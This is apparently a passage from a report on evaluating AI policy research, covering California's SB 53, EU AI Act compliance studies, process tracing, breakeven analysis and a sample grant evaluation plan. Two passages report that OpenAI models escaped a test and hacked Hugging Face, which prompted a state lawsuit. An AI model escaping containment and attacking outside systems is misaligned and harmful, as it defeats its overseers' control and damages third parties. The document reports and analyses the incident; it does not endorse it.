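The hardest objection to answer is that the money would do more good in technical safety research or direct advocacy. In the example, technical work that cut the chance of danger from 20 to 10 percent would save 20 if the government had no rule, and nothing if it already had a permanent rule that prevented all harm. No real rule works that well, but technical work does add less when rules already prevent more of the harm. Someone who doubts that governments will ever regulate AI effectively should therefore prefer technical work, while someone who expects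 them to regulate, perhaps badly, has more reason to fund research on better rules.

California's experience suggests that advocacy and research work best together. SB 1047 passed the legislature but lacked the evidence the governor wanted, so another study might have helped it. SB 53 had the support of an expert report but lost some of its stronger provisions, and probably needed more advocates. Nobody has compared what an extra $1 million would achieve in advocacy with what it would achieve in research.

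A funder who accepts the November forecasts has good reason to put most new money into advocacy and work that can be finished within months, while one who shares Ord's odds should keep funding slower research. Even the first funder would need some researchers, because people who want to slow AI development still disagree about what a law should require, and advocates need a drafted bill before they can ask a legislature to pass it.

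## How the effects could be assessed

It is hard to tell whether funding a draft bill made a difference. The bill may pass, fail, or reappear in another state years later, and whatever happens, many other people will have worked on it. Effects can appear at five levels.

| Level | What an evaluator can observe | How soon | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publications | Papers, briefings, model laws | Months | Whether any official needed them |
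| Use by officials | Requests for advice, citations in bill analyses, borrowed wording | Months to two years | Whether the officials would have decided differently without them |
| Rules adopted | The text of a law or regulation | One to seven years | Whether the rule works, and whether it would have passed anyway |
| Company conduct | Safety frameworks, test results, incident reports | A year or more after the rule starts | Whether the new conduct makes anyone safer |
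| Harm avoided | Incidents and near misses | Years for common harms, perhaps never for catastrophes | What would have happened without the rule |

Publications are the easiest effect to measure because an institute controls them, but for the same reason, counting them reveals little. LawAI's count of more than 30 publications in 2025 would be the same if no legislator had read any of them. An institute can also raise its count by splitting one study into three papers. The number of epidemics prevented can't be inflated that way, but no one can observe it.

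Some effects of this research don't appear in the text of any law. A company may adopt a safety practice because a researcher suggested it. If a legal memo persuades a senator to drop a bad clause from a bill, the only trace may be an email.

### Explaining a single law

Evaluators can use *process tracing* to assess how the governor's expert group affected California's SB 53, since they cannot rerun the 2025 legislative session without the group to see what changes. They list rival explanations for an event, work out what documents and dates they would expect to find if each were true, and look for them. A clue is strong evidence for one explanation if it is likely under that explanation and unlikely under the others.

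Senator Scott Wiener added transparency duties to SB 53 in July 2025. The expert report may have led him to add them, or he may have planned them all along and waited for the US Senate to reject the moratorium on state AI laws. His July 9 press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, credits the group's recommendations in its headline.

Suppose an evaluator starts by giving the report a 50 percent chance of having shaped the amendments. She thinks Wiener would credit it with 95 percent probability if it had, and with 80 percent probability if it hadn't, because he needed the governor's signature either way. The press release should then raise her estimate only to 54 percent. A better clue is that the July draft told the attorney general to weigh the same three factors that the group had recommended for thresholds. If she gives that match a 60 percent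 chance with the report's influence and 5 percent without it, the match alone raises her estimate from 50 to 92 percent. (It is evidence about the threshold clause, and much weaker evidence about the rest of the bill.)

These percentages are invented, but writing them down lets a colleague see exactly where he disagrees. It also helps identify which documents to look for. If Wiener's office drafted the duties before the group published its draft in March 2025, the report can't have inspired them. If the office drafted them in June, the Senate vote on July 1 can't have prompted the drafting, though it may have determined when Wiener made them public.

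Incidents can also be rival explanations for a change in a company's position. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed, after its own models escaped a test and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The timing suggests that the hack influenced OpenAI, but it can't explain the whole shift, because in June, a month before the hack, the company had already proposed a federal law modeled partly on SB 53, with annual audits. An institute that had argued for audits could therefore still have played a part.

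Process tracing is biased toward what people wrote down. Phone calls leave no record, and officials write public documents to persuade. An evaluator may also stop looking once the evidence fits the explanation she expected, so she should list the rival explanations, and the evidence that would count against each, before reading the files.

### Contribution and credit

*Contribution analysis* has the more modest aim of judging whether the research made a real contribution to the result. The evaluator lists the steps by which the research was supposed to have an effect and the assumptions behind each, then gathers evidence on every step and on other influences. For SB 53, the steps would be the governor's request, the report, the bill's wording, the governor's signature and the companies' response. The signature is the least certain step, because Newsom might have signed a narrower bill without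 any report.

The method suits a law with many causes, but a claim to have contributed is hard to refute. The people who draw up the steps often hope for credit themselves and may leave out a trade association or a rival institute. Five institutes can also each truthfully say they contributed to one law, and a funder who supported all five may count it five times. An evaluator can limit both problems by stating in advance what evidence would show that a step had failed, and by asking what the law would have lacked if one institute had stayed away and the other four had still taken part.

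Interviews can fill gaps in the documents, but everyone involved has reasons to slant their answers. Officials like to appear well informed, researchers remember the meetings that went well, and both may depend on the same funders. Job changes within this small field make the problem worse. Thirteen people wrote *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment guide to putting SB 53 into practice. One has since joined the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' reports under the law, and two have joined Coefficient Giving. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also helped lead the governor's expert group, has joined Anthropic. An evaluator who interviewed them about the law's effects would be interviewing employees of its administrator, a major funder and a regulated company.

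Their accounts may still be accurate, and few people know the subject better, but the evaluator should also interview committee staff and the business groups that fought the bill. It helps to ask officials what influenced them before naming any institute, and to compare their answers with emails from the time. The funder shouldn't conduct the interviews, since someone who hopes for a grant or a job is unlikely to tell the funder that its work was useless.

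### How institutes could test themselves

Institutes mostly evaluate themselves. The annual reports of GovAI and LawAI describe staff, publications, advice to officials and the jobs that former fellows took. These reports are useful records of the first two levels, but they don't show what would have happened without the institute, since a fellow who joins the US Senate's staff might have gone there anyway.

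Fellowships offer an unusually good chance to measure effects because they attract far more applicants than they can accept. An institute could choose its strongest applicants as usual, then fill the remaining places by lottery from a group it considers equally qualified. Two years later, it would compare the jobs of the lottery winners and losers.

One round would probably include too few people. If 20 of 40 winners worked in government, compared with 12 of 40 losers, the gap could easily be due to chance. The same percentages over four rounds, with 160 people in each group, would be hard to attribute to chance. The comparison would still not measure whether the fellows made better decisions in government.

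The same approach works for briefings. The economists who told randomly chosen Brazilian mayors about reminder letters could measure the effect on policy because they had thousands of municipalities. An institute couldn't randomize which countries get an AI law, but it could randomize which state legislators' offices it briefs on incident reporting, then count how many ask for more help or change a bill.

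### Whether companies changed

Even when there is good evidence that research produced a law, an evaluator still has to ask whether the law did any good. That depends on whether companies comply, whether they would have behaved the same way without the law, and whether the conduct it requires reduces danger.

Full compliance with SB 53 may overstate how much the law changed. The companies it covers were "basically already doing these things," an analyst at Georgetown University told Bloomberg Law for *AI Companies Wrestle With Compliance of California Safety Law* (2025). *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules from the think tank CSIS, finds that the modest state bills that mirrored industry practice became law while stricter ones failed. Where a law follows existing practice, its main effect may be to stop companies from abandoning that practice later,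 so evaluators would have to estimate whether companies would have abandoned it without the law.

Zhu's *Silent Revision* (2026) offers the most direct before-and-after evidence. SB 53 requires a large developer that materially changes its safety framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Zhu collected every retrievable public version of twelve AI developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments from one version to the next. He counted a change as silent unless a reader of the company's own account of the revision could tell that the particular commitment had changed, and in which direction.

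Overall, 64 percent of material changes were silent by this standard. The share falls to 30 percent if the account only has to mention the type of commitment that changed. Companies left 70 percent of weakened commitments unidentified, compared with 52 percent of strengthened ones.

The table divides the revisions at January 1, 2026, when SB 53 took effect. The last row is a calculation from Zhu's data that counts all of xAI's changes as silent, because xAI published no account of them.

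| Material changes that were silent | Before SB 53 | After SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 56% | 67% |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | 48% |
| All companies that published an account | 60% | 67% |
| The same, plus xAI | 69% | 72% |

The overall increase from 60 to 67 percent does not show that the law made companies more secretive, and Zhu draws no causal conclusion from it. The first figure is based on three revisions and the second on five, mostly by different companies. Of the two companies in both groups, one had an increase and the other a decrease. The figures exclude five revisions for which Anthropic published the text with every change marked. AI models did much of the coding and Zhu was the only human coder, although reruns gave similar overall results.

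The study is more useful for explaining why the duty might fail. A company can justify changing its framework without listing what changed. Zhu proposes requiring a list of every material change and its direction. Companies could comply with little effort, and later evaluators could measure conduct much more easily.

SB 53 also requires companies to follow the frameworks they publish, and the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleges at least three violations by OpenAI. OpenAI's May 2026 framework commits it to assigning each new model a risk tier in four categories, including loss of control. Nolan and Forlini (2026) report in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 in preview and in full, and then GPT-6 Astra, without publishing any tiers. OpenAI says it is confident that it complies, and it did publish assessments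 under an older framework, which doesn't cover loss of control.

A missing tier is easy to verify, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI skipped the underlying assessment. The dispute also points to a possible harm from the law. A company that chooses its own rules, and can pay up to $1 million for breaking one, has a reason to promise less. Zhu's data show no sign of this so far. Among the existing commitments that companies changed, they weakened or removed 78 percent before the law took effect and 72 percent after. (Both figures include commitments that companies moved to less prominent documents.)

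Lawsuits are a poor measure of SB 53's effect. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). But the cover of the office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, not SB 53. An evaluator who credited SB 53 with the case would be counting a lawsuit that California could have brought without it.

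### Europe, and the problem of comparison

Counting documents overstates compliance in Europe. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, and the European Commission has had the power to fine them since August 2, 2026. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), the AI Accountability Lab, a Dublin research group, found summaries for about two thirds of the models it thought needed one. Only one summary came from a Chinese developer. The lab graded 38 of the summaries, and most got a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. None listed the websites the company had crawled, although the official template asks for them.

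In *Studying AI Act Mentions*, Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026) looked for the Act's effects on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing AI models. They searched more than 4 million documentation pages, a million discussions and 73 million records of changes, and found just over 1,500 that explicitly mentioned the Act. Most of the relevant statements on documentation pages concerned who was responsible for compliance, rather than how anyone had complied. Because the search ended only a month after fines became possible, and developers can comply without naming the law, the study is better evidence that people on the site rarely discuss the Act than that few developers comply with it.

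Neither study covers the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code, the part most similar to SB 53. Companies that sign the code must send the EU's AI Office each update to their safety framework, with an explanation of how and why it changed. Outsiders don't automatically see what the office receives. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that reviewed 13 organizations' public documentation, warns that recent laws and voluntary commitments increasingly rely on private disclosure. Security requires some secrecy, but the AI Office could publish yearly totals, such as how many signatories weakened a commitment.

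To separate a law's effect from a general trend, evaluators normally compare the companies it covers with those it doesn't. Suppose covered companies' safety scores rise from 50 to 60 while other companies' rise from 40 to 46. If both groups' scores would have risen by the same amount without the law, the law added 4 points to the covered companies' scores.

This calculation fails for AI companies for several reasons. The same few developers sell the same models in California, Europe and most other places, so regulation affects almost every leading company. A developer that improves its testing to satisfy one government usually improves it for everyone, and competitors may copy it. California's and Europe's rules also took effect within months of each other, so a change in conduct could be a response to either. Finally, there are so few companies that a change at one can account for the entire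 result. If one of five improves by 20 points and the rest stay the same, the average rises by 4.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) shows that such comparisons can support few conclusions. A panel of seven experts grades nine companies on 37 indicators, 35 of them carried over from the previous edition. Between winter 2025 and summer 2026, the overall grades of two of the five American companies fell and one rose. Grades also fell for two of the three Chinese companies graded both times. France's Mistral, which is based in the region with the most extensive AI law, ranked last.

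The grades don't show that American law helped or that European law failed, because the panel judges more than the laws require. One of its two new indicators, for example, covers military use. Mistral also had no earlier grade for comparison. The institute reports that five leading companies published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, while four weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own. Both trends could be real, since a law can require a company to publish a framework without requiring it to promise a pause.

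Comparisons within a company may work better. An evaluator could check whether a developer tests models it sells to the public more thoroughly than similar ones it uses only internally, or whether its conduct changes when a model crosses a compute threshold. Differences between the models would still complicate the result, but the company's management and finances would be the same.

### A breakeven test

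An evaluator can use breakeven analysis to calculate how much a rule would have to achieve to justify its cost, even though nobody can count the catastrophes it prevented. *Challenges in assessing the impacts of regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Gibson and Tang, 2025), a Harvard Kennedy School working paper, includes this method among those suited to AI rules, whose costs and benefits are too uncertain for an ordinary cost-benefit study.

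The calculation takes one line:

required cut in the yearly chance of catastrophe = yearly cost of the rule ÷ loss from the catastrophe

A rule that costs $1 billion a year would break even if it reduced the yearly chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by 1 in 10,000, or 0.01 percentage points. Whether that is easy to achieve depends on how likely the catastrophe was to begin with.

| Yearly chance of catastrophe without the rule | Share of the danger the rule must remove |
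|---|---|
| 1% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 10% |
| 0.02% | 50% |
| 0.005% | More than all of it |

The test helps people who disagree about the danger see whether they also disagree about the rule. Someone who puts the yearly chance at 1 percent should accept the rule even if it reduces the danger only slightly, while someone who puts it at 0.005 percent should reject even a perfect rule at this cost.

A rule that cuts the annual risk of catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points would prevent one catastrophe every 10,000 years on average, so no record of incidents could confirm that it had worked. The cut also has to be a net figure. If the rule reduces the danger from careful companies by 0.03 points but adds 0.025 by helping a reckless rival, the net cut is only 0.005 points, half of what is required. Each further billion-dollar rule would have to remove danger that the others have left, which limits how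 many the same reasoning can justify.

The two dollar figures are also uncertain. A rule that costs companies $1 billion in paperwork may also delay useful products. If it reduced US economic output, about $30 trillion a year, by one hundredth of a percent, the total cost would be $4 billion and the required cut in risk would be four times as large. The loss from a catastrophe can vary much more. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) uses a figure of $10 million per life. At that value, $10 trillion represents a million deaths, and the deaths of everyone in the United States would be a loss of about $3,400 trillion. A $1 billion rule would need to cut the yearly chance of that larger loss by only about 1 in 3.4 million.

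Jones calculates that avoiding a 1 percent risk of death would be worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's average economic output. Spread over two decades, this could justify spending about 5 percent of GDP a year, depending on how effective the spending is, which has not been measured for AI rules.

Gibson and Tang conclude that policymakers should err on the side of caution because the harm could be very large, but should remain able to expand, revise or abandon a rule as evidence arrives. Policymakers can follow both recommendations only if someone collects that evidence. Evaluators can use a breakeven figure even when they cannot observe a rule's benefit, because the rule's costs are much easier to measure. If a rule expected to cost $1 billion turns out to cost $5 billion, its supporters should have to explain why they think it is five times as effective.

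### Forecasting an effect in advance

People find it easy to explain afterward why a policy worked, but a forecast made beforehand is harder to adjust. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimated the day after the announcement that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

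In the project's model, better AI speeds up AI research, which in turn produces better AI. The group estimates a policy's effect by comparing when AI reaches a milestone with and without the policy, under a wide range of assumptions. Anthropic's six-week delay to one training run pushes the milestone back by only a few days because the company's other research continued. Staff and existing models keep improving the training methods during the delay, so the new model can be trained with better ones. The company mainly loses the extra speed that the new model would have given its research during those weeks.

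A rough calculation, not the project's own, shows how small that loss can be. If the new model would have made research 6 percent faster, getting it 42 days late loses about two and a half days of progress (6 percent of 42). If it would have made research 50 percent faster, the loss is 21 days. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how much each new model adds, and the project thinks its figure is slightly too low.

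In the same model, a shorter delay that recurs has a larger effect. Anthropic is also trying a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for research on stronger AI. If it did this throughout the period of rapid progress, Lifland expects it would delay full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the project's model separately and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They agree that the effect is limited because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

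Two results from one model aren't independent confirmation, and the model's results had recently implied that the speedup in AI progress its makers now infer was almost impossible. No one will be able to check the figure of two or three days, because no one will see when dangerous capabilities would have arrived without the delay. Even if someone could, an effect that small would be hard to detect because release dates ordinarily vary by far more.

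The forecast is still useful for comparing policies, and it shows that the length of a pause is a bad measure of its effect. But it measures only one kind of benefit. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He also says that the main purpose was to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft. An evaluator could test this by having outside specialists try to steal a dummy file before and after the six weeks, and by comparing the new model's behavior in alignment tests with its predecessor's. If neither security nor alignment improved, the pause would have failed at its main purpose, whatever its effect on timelines.

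### A sample evaluation plan

A funder can avoid many of these problems by agreeing on how to evaluate the work before paying for it. Suppose it plans a two-year, $1 million grant to help a state agency define which AI incidents companies must report. The amounts and cutoffs below are examples, and a funder should adjust them to the project.

| When | What the evaluator checks | Good result | Result that ends or changes the grant |
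|---|---|---|---|
| Before the grant | Whether an agency plans to decide within two years, and what wording it would use today | The agency confirms the date and supplies its current draft | No agency wants the answer |
| Month 6 | Whether two outside reviewers, working separately, sort 100 past incidents the same way under the new definition | They agree on at least 85 | They agree on fewer than 70, even after one revision |
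| Month 12 | Agency drafts, emails and meeting records | Officials have used or asked for the work | The agency has dropped the decision or already made it |
| Month 24 | The adopted wording, compared with the draft saved at the start | It changed as the research recommended, and no rival explanation fits better | The wording is unchanged, so the funder doesn't renew |
| Month 42 | A random sample of company records that the agency is allowed to inspect | Companies reported at least 80 percent of serious incidents | They reported fewer than half, so the institute advises the agency to rewrite the rule |

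The saved draft matters most, because without it an evaluator in the second year would have to ask officials what they would have written, and they may not remember. The funder should also hire the evaluator at the start, for perhaps $50,000, and agree that she will publish the results whatever they are. She shouldn't depend on the institute for future work.

Before the work begins, the funder, the institute and two outsiders should each write down the chance that the agency adopts the recommended definition, both with the grant and without it. If the funder says 30 percent with the grant and 20 percent without, it is claiming a 10-point effect. One decision isn't enough to test that claim, and even a comparison of funded projects with equally good ones that narrowly missed funding would need about 300 in each group to detect such a difference reliably. But a funder can find out much sooner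 that it is too optimistic. If it gives each of 20 independent projects a 30 percent chance and none succeeds, the probability of that result would have been less than 1 in 1,000 had its forecasts been right.

The plan should name signs of harm just as precisely:

- Companies stop keeping records of minor failures so that they have nothing to report.
- The agency receives so many trivial reports that serious ones wait more than a week for a reader.
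- Attackers learn of a software flaw from a report before the company has fixed it.
- Legislators cite the research as a reason to drop a stronger safeguard that its authors didn't mean to replace.

If attackers exploit a leaked report, the institute should immediately advise the agency to suspend that part of the rule. The other signs should prompt a review within a month, because each has possible explanations besides the research. For instance, companies may be recording fewer failures because fewer occur, and interviews with engineers could help to establish whether this is the reason.

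Some reasons for stopping are unrelated to results. The funder should end the grant if the institute hides an unwelcome finding, and the institute should be free to leave, with its costs paid, if the funder presses it to change a finding. If a project ends because the agency dropped its decision, three more months of salary would let the staff publish what they have learned and find other work. Without that salary, they would have a strong reason to tell the evaluator that the agency was still interested.
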